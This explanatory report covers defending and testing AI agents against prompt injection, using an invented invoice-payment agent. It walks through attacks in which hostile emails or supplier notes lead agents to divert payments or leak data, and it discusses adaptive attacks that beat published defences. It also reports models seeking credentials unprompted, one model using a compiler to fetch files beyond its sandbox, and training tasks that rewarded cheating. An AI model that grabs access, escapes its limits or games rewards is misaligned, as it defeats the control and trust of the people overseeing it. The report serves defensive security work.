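In the paper's map-reduce example, which is close to the invoice agent's work, an assistant must find this month's invoices among many files and email the information to the accounting department. A naive assistant might follow instructions in a hostile file and send private documents to the attacker. With map-reduce, a separate model checks each file and outputs only whether it is an invoice. A hostile file can still cause a wrong classification, but an attacker could achieve as much by planting a real invoice.

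None of the patterns checks whether the information is true. A fixed plan can also be dangerous if the planned tools are powerful. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant whose plan allows only a search command and a command for moving files. Injected text could still make it find sensitive files and copy them to a public network drive. In their ten case studies, they describe the loss of usefulness but do not measure task completion. They think general-purpose agents built on current language models are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees, but that agents built for one particular job can be secure.

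### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, combines the dual-model and code-then-execute patterns. One model receives only the trusted request and writes a program. A second model, which has no tools, extracts information from untrusted text when the program calls it. An interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from and who may receive it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks those records against security policies.

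For the invented invoice agent, the program might look like this:

```
email    = read_next_email()
invoice  = extract(email, ["supplier_number", "amount"])
supplier = look_up(invoice.supplier_number)
pay(supplier.account, invoice.amount)
```

An instruction in an email to edit the supplier's record has no effect, because the program has no such step and the model that wrote the program never sees the email. The email can still determine the two extracted values. A false amount would reach the payment tool unless a policy compared it with the original order. If a carelessly written program also took the account number from the email, only a policy on the origin of account numbers would stop the theft.

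CaMeL therefore guarantees that untrusted text cannot change the sequence of steps in the program, and that data reaches a tool only as the policies allow. This guarantee assumes that the original request is trustworthy, the policies are correct, and nobody has tampered with the interpreter or the tools. It also helps if the planning model writes good code, since a badly written program can fail at a harmless task.

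The measured drop in task completion varies widely. According to Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, CaMeL's designers reported that it completed 77% of tasks in their headline test, against 84% without the defence, and that the loss ranged from 3 to 32 percentage points across six model configurations. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) gives an outside measurement with two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Attacks succeeded in at most 0.28% of cases, but the completion rate for harmless tasks fell by 16 to 40 percentage points. The largest losses came on AgentDyn, a benchmark whose tasks depend more on information the agent discovers along the way. *Twin Agent* (2026) explains that such tasks suffer because a plan made before the agent reads anything cannot use what it later finds, unless the system allows some replanning or feedback.

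### Turning a written policy into a gate

A gate is software that checks each tool call against fixed rules and lets the agent plan as it likes. Someone has to write those rules. Yu and colleagues built a compiler, NOMOS, that derives them from an ordinary policy document in four stages:

1. Software splits the document into clauses.
2. A language model proposes rules for each clause, choosing conditions from a fixed vocabulary. It does this five times, and a majority vote decides which rules survive.
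3. Ordinary software checks whether each rule can work with the available tools, and repairs or rejects it if not.
4. The gate receives the remaining rules, each with the sentence it came from.

The third stage matters because models write plausible rules that fail in use. One shop's instructions said to authenticate each customer before doing anything else, and the model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two tools that perform authentication. When Yu and colleagues switched off all the checks, 8 of 14 rules for an airline and 3 of 5 for a shop could not work.

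The gate uses no language model when it judges a call. For a proposed call $c$ and a set of recorded facts $F$, each rule $r$ has a condition $\phi_r(c, F)$ that is either true or false. A rule of the "forbidden" type blocks the call if

$$\phi_r(c, F) = \text{true},$$

and a rule of the "precondition" type blocks it if

$$\phi_r(c, F) = \text{false}.$$

A condition generally counts as false when the fact it depends on is missing. A rule that forbids a call when the condition is true then lets the call through, while a precondition, which requires the condition to be true, blocks it. Preconditions are therefore safer for anything that needs authorisation. The facts come only from fields in tool results and from the user's own messages. An injected sentence saying that the user has approved a transfer does not count as a fact.

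For AgentDojo's simulated bank, the compiler produced three rules. The most important one allows payments only to recipients the user has named or who appear in the account's transaction history. Attacks succeeded in 46.5% of 288 attempts without the rules and in none with them, although the agent still tried to make the attacker's tool call in 122 cases. The share of harmless tasks completed fell from 79.2% to 70.8%, but with only 16 different tasks, that drop could be due to chance.

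The gate refuses one legitimate task, paying a bill whose account number appears only in the bill, because it cannot distinguish a genuine new account from a false one. In 8 of the 288 attempts, it also let through payments that the attacker's text had prompted, because the agent sent them to recipients already in the history. Yu and colleagues add that an attacker might get onto the trusted list by first sending the victim a payment. The reliability of a list of approved accounts therefore depends on how accounts are added to it.

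Yu and colleagues work for a company that keeps the gate's code secret, and they wrote the bank's policy themselves. But they used a public benchmark and published every rule. The same rules also kept every attack from achieving the attacker's goal when a different model ran the agent.

### What a human approver can catch

An action can look normal on its own and still complete an attack. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the external auditor only the totals. A supplier's note with hidden instructions makes the agent copy the individual invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look right, and the request doesn't show what is in the file.

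They tested how well people catch such problems. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them harmful, using one of four screens:

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the tool call as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
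| Also the user's original instructions and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, and the benefit of arranging it better is uncertain. After adjustment, the last screen reduced harmful approvals by about 8 percentage points compared with the log, but the plausible range ran from a 20-point reduction to a 4-point increase. When the harm depended on a chain of earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with either screen.

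Approvers at work might do better or worse than the study's volunteers. An experienced accounts clerk might do better because they know the suppliers. But half the requests in the study were harmful, while a clerk might see one false payment among hundreds of legitimate ones, and people who rarely find anything wrong tend to look less carefully.

Too many approval requests also wear people out. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompts were uninformative. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine and doesn't show what the script does. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval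 prompts in products show only a raw command on one line. The "always allow" button spares users further prompts but quietly widens what the agent can do alone.

Approving a whole plan at once reduces the number of requests, but the approver must then foresee what each step will do. Software can instead settle the routine cases. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) tested agents that track which data is untrusted and hide it from the planning model where possible. These agents needed human help less often and completed more tasks than agents that only checked policies, especially when the right steps didn't depend on the untrusted data.

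Human approval works best for a small number of important actions that the approver can check against an independent source. For example, a payment is suitable if the clerk approving it can see the original order. The clerk should not rely on the agent's explanation, since an attacker who controls the agent can write that too.

### Filters and model training

Filters and training lower the chance of a successful attack but not the damage it can do. David C warns particularly against lists of forbidden phrases, which an attacker can avoid by rewording. Filters that use a trained classifier handle new wording better but also block harmless text. In *When Tool Outputs Become Commands*, a detector tested with GPT-4o-mini cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 15.8% to 3.9%, but the share of harmless tasks completed fell from 72.5% to 44.2%. Marking outside text as data did not reduce the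 share of harmless tasks completed, but 13.3% of attacks still succeeded.

Training can make models much more resistant to injected instructions. Yu and colleagues cite a version of Meta SecAlign, an open model trained for this purpose, that followed 1.9% of AgentDojo's attacks. They also tested one model that refused most attacks before they reached the gate. But an attacker who can send a hundred emails needs only one to succeed, and attacks adapted to a defence usually succeed more often than a fixed set of test attacks.

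*AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model as an inspector. It sees the user's request, the proposed call and a cleaned summary of earlier steps, but never the raw outside text. It checks whether the tool suits the agent's role, whether the call serves the user's goal, and whether details such as the recipient match the request. The attack success rate fell to 0.65%, and the agents completed only 1.45% fewer tasks on average. That is a very good result, but Ying and colleagues tested only hand-written attacks, not ones that a computer optimises against a particular model. When the inspector rejects a call, the agent revises it once and the revised call runs without a second inspection, which would be hard to justify for a payment tool.

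Filters and training are still worth having alongside stronger controls. If the model produces fewer bad drafts, the clerk has fewer to catch.

### How much usefulness the limits cost

The most serious objection to strict limits is that people want agents precisely because they can adapt to what they find. A secure agent that refuses half its work is a poor purchase, and its users may look for ways around the limits. These are some of the measured costs on AgentDojo:

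| Defence and test | Successful attacks, before and after | Harmless tasks completed, before and after | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool filter, bank | 46.5% → 11.8% | 79.2% → 58.3% | Yu and colleagues |
| NOMOS gate, bank | 46.5% → 0% | 79.2% → 70.8% | Yu and colleagues |
| NOMOS gate, office messaging | 70.5% → 0% | 90.5% → 14.3% | Yu and colleagues |
| CaMeL, GPT-4o-mini | 15.8% → 0.1% | 72.5% → 40.9% | *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* |
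| CaMeL, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 33.3% → 0.3% | 87.7% → 71.7% | *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* |
| SARA, GPT-4o-mini | 15.8% → 0.1% | 72.5% → 66.7% | *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* |
| SARA, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 33.3% → 0.6% | 87.7% → 81.2% | *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* |

The tool filter did badly because it chooses the tools for a whole task in advance and sometimes removes one the task needs. The two results for NOMOS show how much its performance depends on the job. In the bank, users mostly pay people they have named or paid before. In office messaging, a typical request is to summarise an article that a colleague has posted and send the summary to the team. The agent has to open a link that the user never named, and the gate cannot distinguish it from an attacker's link. Yu and colleagues say that tuning this rule cannot remove the problem.

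SARA, the system proposed in *When Tool Outputs Become Commands*, is the most direct reply to the objection. It lets outside text supply details for a task the user has authorised, but not add to the task. If the user asks the agent to find the quarterly report and send it to Alice, a search result may supply the file's name but not a second recipient. Across both benchmarks, SARA reduced the share of harmless tasks completed by 6 to 12 percentage points, against 16 to 40 for CaMeL, and at most 0.63% of attacks succeeded. However, its guarantee is weaker because SARA has to interpret what the user meant, and the paper acknowledges that this interpretation can be wrong.

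Rules enforced outside the model can reduce how many tasks an agent completes, even when a person grants the approvals the rules require. *Bounded Agents* (2026) measured an 8.6-point drop in task completion in a test that simulated those approvals.

The objection is therefore strong for a general office assistant but much weaker for an agent with one repetitive job. An invoice agent, for example, rarely needs to find out whom to pay, because the supplier is usually already on file. When a supplier is new, a person should be involved anyway.

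### The invoice agent redesigned

The invented subsidiary can keep most of the agent's usefulness with this design:

1. For each email, a fresh copy of the model with no tools fills in a form with the supplier number, invoice number, order number, amount and due date. Software rejects any entry in the wrong format and passes nothing else on.
2. The agent receives the form but never the email. It can look up the supplier's orders and draft a payment.
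3. The payment software takes the bank account from the supplier's record. It rejects the draft if the amount exceeds what remains unpaid on the order or if the subsidiary has already paid the invoice.
4. A clerk compares the draft with the original invoice and order. Approval creates a credential that works once, for that payment only.
5. Another clerk handles every change of bank details and first calls the supplier on the number already on file. The agent has no tool for this.

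If the agent makes about 330 payments a month and the clerk takes five minutes to check each one, the checks take 27.5 hours a month and cost €1,100 at €40 an hour. The agent still does most of the sorting and reading of 4,000 emails.

Before the redesign, an attacker with direct access to the agent's tools could divert up to €6 million in a month. Now the same attacker can draft payments but not send them, so the worst-case loss from the tools alone is zero. This assumes that the clerk checks each draft before approving it. If the clerk approved everything, the money could still go only to accounts on file, so a stranger would get nothing. But a dishonest supplier could be paid early for work it hadn't done, up to the value of its open orders, which would be €54,000 for three orders of €18,000 each.

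It is uncertain how much of that a real clerk would stop. If clerks missed false payments as often as the volunteers missed harmful requests, the expected loss on those three orders would be about €30,000 with the plainest screen and €13,000 with the best. An attacker could also make the agent draft early payments on every open order at once. Honest suppliers would probably return the money, but the subsidiary might run short of cash, so the payment software should also have a daily limit.

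Some risks remain:

- Leaked supplier data: the agent can still look up all 1,200 suppliers' orders. It has no tool for sending messages, and the software should write the payment reference itself so that the agent can't hide data there. An intruder who stole the agent's credentials could still read the orders, and any outside company that hosts the model still receives the emails.
- A misleading draft: a hostile email can put a false amount or order number on its own form. The order limits the amount, but the clerk has to notice that the work was never done.
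- A missed invoice: the model may misread a genuine invoice, so the supplier is paid late.
- Ordinary fraud: a criminal can still try to persuade the clerk that a supplier has changed banks. If the call to the supplier fails to expose the lie, the next €18,000 goes to the criminal.

The redesign also relies on the payment software, which now enforces most of the limits. Anyone who can change that software, or the list of bank accounts it uses, can steal the money without deceiving the agent. The subsidiary should therefore restrict who can edit either one at least as strictly as it restricts the agent.

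## Testing the agent and judging the risk that remains

Fixed limits in the payment software provide most of the redesigned invoice agent's protection, and they are the easiest part to test. A tester calls the agent's tools directly, as an attacker in full control of the agent would, and tries to pay an account that isn't on file. If one payment goes through, the software has a defect, and nobody should run the agent until an engineer has fixed it.

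The attack success rate, meaning how often a hostile email deceives the model, is much harder to measure because it depends heavily on who wrote the emails and how hard they tried.

### How a test is built

Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *GreyZone*, a benchmark built on ten real open-source applications, define a test scenario as

$$\sigma = \langle \mathcal{A}, s_0, \mathcal{P}, g, C, O \rangle$$

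The table explains the six elements using one of the paper's scenarios, about a shopping assistant, and a test that would suit the invented invoice agent.

| Element | Shopping assistant | Invented invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathcal{A}$: the agent and everything it connects to | An assistant for an online shop's customers | A copy of the agent, mailbox and payment software, with no route to the bank |
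| $s_0$: the starting state, including the task | A customer asks for a check of product reviews and a summary of recent orders | Twenty ordinary invoices are waiting |
| $\mathcal{P}$: the security policy | Outside sellers must not see the customer's data | Each draft payment must match the amount on its invoice |
| $g$: the attacker's goal | The agent emails the data to a seller | The agent drafts a larger payment than the invoice asks for |
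| $C$: limits on the attacker | A seller can post a product review | A supplier can send emails but gets no reply |
| $O$: the "oracle", a program that decides whether the attack worked | It looks for real customer data in outgoing email | It compares each draft with the known amount |

The oracle has to check what happened, because an agent may say it has sent data when it hasn't. In GreyZone's banking application, the oracle records the existing transactions only after the attacker has planted the hostile text, so that the attacker's preparations aren't counted as the agent's actions. A run that breaks down before the hostile email arrives doesn't show that the agent resisted the attack. Zhou and colleagues left ten invalid or incomplete attempts out of their results for reasons like this.

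How many attempts the attacker gets, and whether they may study the failures to write better attacks, affect the result more than anything in the table. A static test replays a fixed collection of hostile texts, which takes little effort to run and is easy to repeat. In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises the attack in response to the defence, as a criminal would.

The tester should also run the same tasks without any hostile text, because an agent that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero but is useless. These runs can also reveal harm that the agent causes by itself. Anthropic's September 2026 system card (a developer's report on a model's tests) for Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 describes computer tasks that led to a login screen for which the models had no password. In every task, all the production Claude models tried to get credentials in some way, although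 no attacker had told them to, so a count of successful injections would have missed this behavior.

The same card warns that flaws in a simulated setting can reveal to the model that it is being tested, so that it behaves differently than in real use. It also warns that a model can reach things outside its test environment. One of Anthropic's partners put Fable 5.1 in a sandbox but let it send code to an outside compiler, and in one of thousands of trials the model used the compiler to fetch files it should not have had. A test copy of the invoice agent therefore needs realistic suppliers and invoices, but it must have no access to working bank credentials.

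### AgentDojo and NIST's hijacking tests

Researchers have used AgentDojo, a set of tests from ETH Zurich, to measure the drawbacks of many defences. Its four settings are a simulated bank, an office workspace, a travel service and the messaging program Slack. Each test pairs an ordinary user task with an "injection task", which is what the attacker wants the agent to do. The attack succeeds if the agent completes it.

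In January 2025, NIST published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which describes an experiment showing how misleading a fixed set of attacks can be. Staff at what is now NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates AI models, ran the experiment. They chose an agent based on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet because it was among the best at resisting AgentDojo's attacks. The strongest of those attacks worked 11% of the time.

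CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) then wrote new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on a random subset of the office tasks and measured them on the rest, so that they could not tailor an attack to the scored tasks. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, with the same model and the same kind of task, and only the effort behind the attack had changed. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, which suggests that a criminal would not need to know much about a company's systems.

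The model is long out of date, so neither figure can be applied to an agent sold today, though the method is less dated. CAISI also spent several days repairing bugs in AgentDojo's scenarios and adding attacks that the benchmark lacked, such as getting the agent to run a program from an untrusted address or send out all of a user's cloud files. These new attacks often succeeded too. A company that uses a public benchmark unchanged will have the benchmark's bugs and gaps in its own tests.

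An average success rate over many attack goals can also hide how often the most harmful attacks succeed. Across five injection tasks, CAISI's attacks succeeded 57% of the time. The tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting a user's five largest files and demanding a ransom. Getting the agent to download and run a malicious script was both easy and very harmful. Large-scale theft of files succeeded less often, but CAISI warns against ignoring it because the damage would be much greater. For the invented subsidiary, a single rate that combined inflated payment drafts with badly worded summaries would be of little use.

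### Adaptive attacks on published defences

Nine months later, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reported a similar finding on a larger scale. The researchers, who included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences. Some were meant to stop prompt injection and others to stop jailbreaks, in which users try to get a model to do what its developer forbids. The new attacks, whose results Willison discusses, beat most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

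The automated attacks all repeat the same loop. They produce candidate texts, score how close each comes to the goal, and use the best to produce the next batch. Nasr and colleagues ran versions of this loop that used the model's gradients, reinforcement learning and genetic search. They also held an online contest with more than 500 participants. The gradient method was unreliable, and they generally recommend methods that work directly on text, including human testing.

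Their clearest results are for two simple defences. Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text. AgentDojo's static attacks had success rates as low as 1% against these defences. The search attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against both, and human participants found 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on prompt sandwiching. The 12 defences also included Meta SecAlign, the specially trained model that had followed only 1.9% of AgentDojo's attacks in another test. Nasr and colleagues conclude that none of the 12 withstands strong adaptive attacks.

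The rates above 90% are probably too high as a forecast for an invoice agent's mailbox. Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether a defence could be broken and did not study how much that would cost, so they deliberately gave the attacker generous computing power and, in some tests, access to the model's internals. A fraudster who emails the invoice agent gets no score after each attempt and may learn only weeks later whether money has arrived.

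But a fraudster can pay for access to most commercial models, as anyone can, build a rough copy of an invoice agent, and send the real agent only the email that worked best on the copy. CAISI's attacks kept working in settings they weren't written for. A low attack success rate on a fixed set of attacks is an even poorer forecast, since it mainly shows that the agent resists attacks everyone already knows.

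### Public contests

Contests can test agents against many inventive attackers at once. The security company Gray Swan held one, and CAISI and AISI helped analyse the data. According to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents based on 13 frontier models. The agents used tools, wrote code or operated a computer. At least one attack succeeded against each model.

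The contest is good evidence that none of the 13 models was immune, which fits the theoretical arguments, but the headline that every model was broken doesn't show how often each one failed. If the attempts were spread evenly, each model faced about 19,000, so even a model that failed only once in 10,000 attempts would probably have been broken at least once.

The differences between models are more useful to a buyer. Participants found far more successful attacks on some models than on others, and more capable models were not always more secure. Some attacks worked across many models and scenarios. Attacks that beat a robust model were especially likely to work on a less robust one, but not the reverse. A company that switches to a cheaper, less robust model should therefore expect attacks developed against the old model to work on the new one.

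### What developers report about recent models

Developers now publish prompt injection results for many of their models, and the results have improved quickly. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, on a Gray Swan benchmark, a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and that the rate rose to 63% with 100 attempts. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 did worse, with rates as high as 92%.

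The February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6 varied widely by use. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded, according to VentureBeat. When the same model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. After 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. For Opus 4.8, in May, VentureBeat reports that 31.5% of attempts against a browser agent succeeded without safeguards and 0.5% with them.

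Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, reports no successful attack on a browser agent in 129 test scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. On a general Gray Swan test, 2.0% of attacks succeeded within 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. These are remarkable improvements in less than a year, but they were measured on Opus 5. Anthropic has since released other models, including the one announced in November in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and a company that chooses Fable 5.2 needs figures for that model.

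OpenAI separates direct from indirect injection. In August it reported that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks written by GPT-Red, a model trained to attack other models. In the indirect tests, Sol failed on 3.77% of attacks, and two other versions of GPT-5.6, Terra and Luna, failed on 3.32% and 2.94%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* points out that these are success rates in OpenAI's test environments, not the chance of a real breach. According to Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol was 99.99% robust to direct injection and 97.13% robust to indirect injection. The indirect figure, which means that 2.87% of attacks worked, is the one that matters for an agent that reads strangers' email.

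*FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security company PromptArmor, tests models on long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor says it is the only known benchmark with successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. If so, the model is hard to attack but not immune, despite its clean results on other benchmarks.

It is tempting to put all these numbers in order. The table shows why nobody should:

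| Model | Test | Attempts and safeguards | Successful attacks | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 10 attempts | 33.6% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 1 attempt, no safeguards | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser | Per attempt, no safeguards | 31.5% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser | Per attempt, with safeguards | 0.5% | VentureBeat |
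| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan general test | 15 attempts | 5.5% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan general test | 15 attempts | 2.0% | The Decoder |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect tests | Average across OpenAI's tests | 3.77% | TechRepublic |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect tests | Average across OpenAI's tests | 2.87% | Cross |

Opus 4.8 appears three times, with rates of 31.5%, 0.5% and 5.5%. Each could be quoted truthfully, but the tests differ in what the agent was doing, which safeguards were on, who wrote the attacks and what counted as success. Some count individual attempts, while others count scenarios in which at least one attempt worked, which gives a higher figure for the same model. OpenAI has also reported robustness, where a higher score is better, and its earlier card for GPT-5.5 covered only known attacks on connectors to other services. Even the drop from 3.77%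 to 2.87% shows progress only if OpenAI used comparable attacks both times.

A fair comparison changes one thing and keeps everything else the same. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) uses a study of 14 models to develop an adaptive method that isolates variables in this way. A buyer can do the same on a small scale. If the subsidiary is choosing between two models for the hypothetical invoice agent, it should test both with the same invoices, tools, safeguards and attacker's budget. The attacker should also get equal time to adapt to each model. Otherwise, the model the attacks were first written for will look worse than it is.

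### Can an automated tool do the testing?

Several companies and open-source projects offer software that writes attacks and sends them to an agent. Unlike most benchmarks, which measure agents, GreyZone measures these tools. Zhou and colleagues ran four of them, Promptfoo, Dreadnode, PyRIT and DeepTeam, three times each on 46 scenarios, for 552 runs in all. The tools caused a confirmed breach in 21.0% to 25.4% of runs.

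The low rates might mean that the agents were secure or that the attacks were weak. The agents ran on small models, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, which were not the strongest available in November 2026, so weak attacks are plausibly part of the explanation, although the applications' permissions and workflow can also stop an attack. The tools did not all find the same breaches. The best two each breached 15 scenarios, and all four together breached 18. Four scenarios were breached by only one tool, in only one of its three runs, so a company that ran that tool once could easily have missed them.

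One scenario resembles the hostile supplier email. The attacker fills in the fields of an invoice to make a banking agent pay the attacker. The attack failed in all 12 runs, but this is weak evidence that the agent is secure, because there were few runs and each allowed only one planted text. If the runs were independent, the true success rate could still be as high as 22% at 95% confidence. Zhou and colleagues also say that a negative result does not show that the agent is secure.

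Automated tools are still worth using. A run took between 1 and 2.25 minutes on average, depending on the tool, so a company can do hundreds of runs after every change. It makes sense to run more than one tool regularly and to pay skilled people to attack the agent before it first handles real money.

### The arithmetic of many attempts

A success rate per attempt sounds small until someone multiplies the attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

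$$P = 1-(1-p)^n$$

Suppose each hostile email has a 1% chance of success and attackers send 20 a month to the hypothetical invoice agent. The chance of at least one success in a month is $1-0.99^{20}$, or about 18%. Over a year, with 240 emails, it is $1-0.99^{240}$, or about 91%. At the 2.87% rate reported for GPT-6 Sol, 24 independent attempts would give attackers a roughly even chance of at least one success.

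A test in which every attack fails also leaves more doubt about the true success rate than people expect. Suppose a tester makes 300 attempts and none succeeds. If the true rate were 1%, this would still happen with probability $0.99^{300}$, about 5%, so the result is consistent with a true rate of up to about 1% at 95% confidence. After $n$ attempts with no successes, the upper limit is approximately $3/n$. For Opus 5's 129 browser scenarios, this gives about 2.3%, if one treats them as a random sample of the situations a browser agent will meet.

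Together, these two calculations show how much testing a useful guarantee would require. To keep the yearly chance of a successful attack below 5% with 240 attempts, $p$ must be below about 0.02%. Demonstrating that at 95% confidence takes about 14,000 attempts without a success. At two minutes each, one after another, they would take nearly three weeks. A company could run them in parallel, but it would still need thousands of meaningfully different attacks.

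### Why real attempts are not independent

The formula assumes that attempts are independent and have the same chance of success. For a fixed set of attacks, that assumption overstates how much repeated attempts help the attacker. The Decoder's figures for Opus 4.5 show a success rate of 4.7% for one attempt, from which the formula predicts 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. CAISI found the same pattern when it repeated its five attacks 25 times each. The average rate rose from 57% to 80%, whereas independent attempts would have raised it to nearly 100%. Some combinations of task and attack hardly ever work, however often the attacker tries, and others work nearly every time.

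An attacker who adapts causes the opposite error. The attacker can learn from each failure, so the chance of success rises from one attempt to the next, and a rate measured at the start is too low for later attempts. Successes also cluster once the attacker finds a text that works. Suppose, again as an illustration, that the first of a month's 20 emails succeeds by luck and the attacker sends the same text 19 more times. If it works 80% of the time, about 15 more will succeed, and an owner who had planned for two or three successes a year will have about 16 in a month.

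Dependence between attempts also weakens the claim about 300 clean attempts. If a tester rewords one idea 300 times, the result is closer to one attempt than to 300. Even with 300 unrelated attacks, the 95% confidence level accounts only for chance in which attacks were drawn from that collection, not for an attacker with a better collection. A static test of spotlighting could have measured the attack success rate very precisely at around 1%, and Nasr and colleagues' search attack would still have succeeded more than 95% of the time.

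The arithmetic is best used to show that an agent is not safe enough. Where one successful attack would be a disaster, a success rate of 1% under weak attacks is already intolerable. But a low rate cannot show that the agent is safe enough. This is a good reason to prefer designs like the redesigned invoice agent, in which a deceived model can do little damage and a precise estimate of $p$ is unnecessary.

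### What a test report must contain

A director who has to decide about an agent needs enough detail to see what the tester tried and what the result covers. At a minimum, the report should state:

- the exact system: the model's version and settings, the system prompt, tools, permissions, data sources and safeguards
- the attacker: what they could reach, what they knew about the design, how much time they had, and whether they could revise their attacks
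- the number of different attacks, how often the tester repeated each, and how many runs failed for technical reasons
- the results for each goal, as counts such as "3 of 300" instead of a single average
- the share of harmless tasks the agent completed under the same settings
- how the tester decided that an attack had worked, with logs that would let someone else check
- what the engineers changed afterwards, and whether the tester attacked the changed system again

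Reports often neglect the last item. After engineers block the reported attacks, repeating them shows only that the repair works against those attacks. The tester should also get a chance to adapt the attacks to the repair.

A vendor's report on its model covers only part of this. The invented subsidiary could learn from Anthropic or OpenAI how the model behaves in the developer's test environments, but no developer has tested it with the subsidiary's forms, payment software and clerk. A vendor may also test with safeguards that the customer hasn't bought or has switched off. In the browser results for Opus 4.8, the safeguards made a more than sixtyfold difference.

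### Who accepts the risk that remains

The tester should describe the remaining risk, and someone else should decide whether to accept it. Engineers who built the agent want to see it in use, and a security team isn't responsible for the money that might be lost. For the invented invoice agent, the finance director is a natural choice because that director is responsible for the payments. The subsidiary's management body has duties under NIS2, so it should at least see the decision, and should make the decision itself if the possible loss is large.

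A statement accepting a risk has to specify a particular loss, because "We accept the risk of prompt injection" commits nobody to anything. For example, the director could sign a statement that a supplier might obtain an inflated payment of up to €18,000 on an open order, that the clerk is the main safeguard, and that a daily limit caps the total. The statement should also name the test it relies on and its expiry date.

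Test results can help with the decision only alongside an estimate of how often attackers will try. Suppose that 1% of hostile emails produce an inflated draft, and that the clerk misses 24.2% of those drafts, as the volunteers with the best approval screen did. About 0.24% of attempts then end in a false payment. With 20 attempts a month and €18,000 lost on each false payment, the expected loss is about €10,500 a year. With two attempts a month, it is about €1,000.

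The subsidiary could ask the engineer who ordered the work to confirm each amount. At two minutes for each of 330 payments a month and €40 an hour, this would cost €5,280 a year. It would be worth the money if attackers tried 20 times a month and the engineer caught at least half of the false amounts the clerk missed, but not if attackers tried only twice a month. No laboratory test can determine the actual number of attempts, because that depends on what arrives in the mailbox.

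Multiplying the two failure rates also underestimates the risk if the same trick can cause both failures. An attacker who knows that a clerk checks each draft will choose an amount that looks plausible to a person. The director should therefore treat €10,500 as a rough figure and ask whether the company could afford several losses in one month. If it could not, a low expected loss does not justify accepting the risk. If a sole trader would bear the loss, the director should add a control or promise compensation.

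### When to test again

These changes should end the old acceptance until someone has repeated the relevant tests:

| Change | What to repeat | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A new model, or a new version of the same one | All tests of the model's resistance, with new attacks | A more capable model is not always more secure, and a cheaper one may fall to attacks the old one resisted |
| A new tool or wider permission | Direct calls to every tool, alone and in combination; then attacks aimed at the new action | The worst possible loss may have grown |
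| A new data source | Attacks placed in that source | Someone new may be able to write to the agent |
| A new system prompt, safeguard or model setting | The adaptive tests and the harmless tasks | For Opus 4.8 with safeguards on, switching off extended thinking moved the browser result from 0.5% to zero |
| A new approval screen or a different approver | The test of what people notice | The clerk is part of the defence |

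A new model may also need a new test environment. Anthropic found that about half of the computer-use exercises in its training for Mythos 5.1 rewarded cheating or left an opening for it. Its staff had checked the exercises beforehand, but with older, less capable models that couldn't find the openings. A company that tests a new model in an old environment may likewise miss flaws that the model could exploit.

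Vendors sometimes update a hosted model without much notice, so the subsidiary should ask for a fixed version and a warning before the vendor withdraws it. If the vendor won't agree, the subsidiary can at least run a small automated test every night to detect changes in the agent's behaviour.

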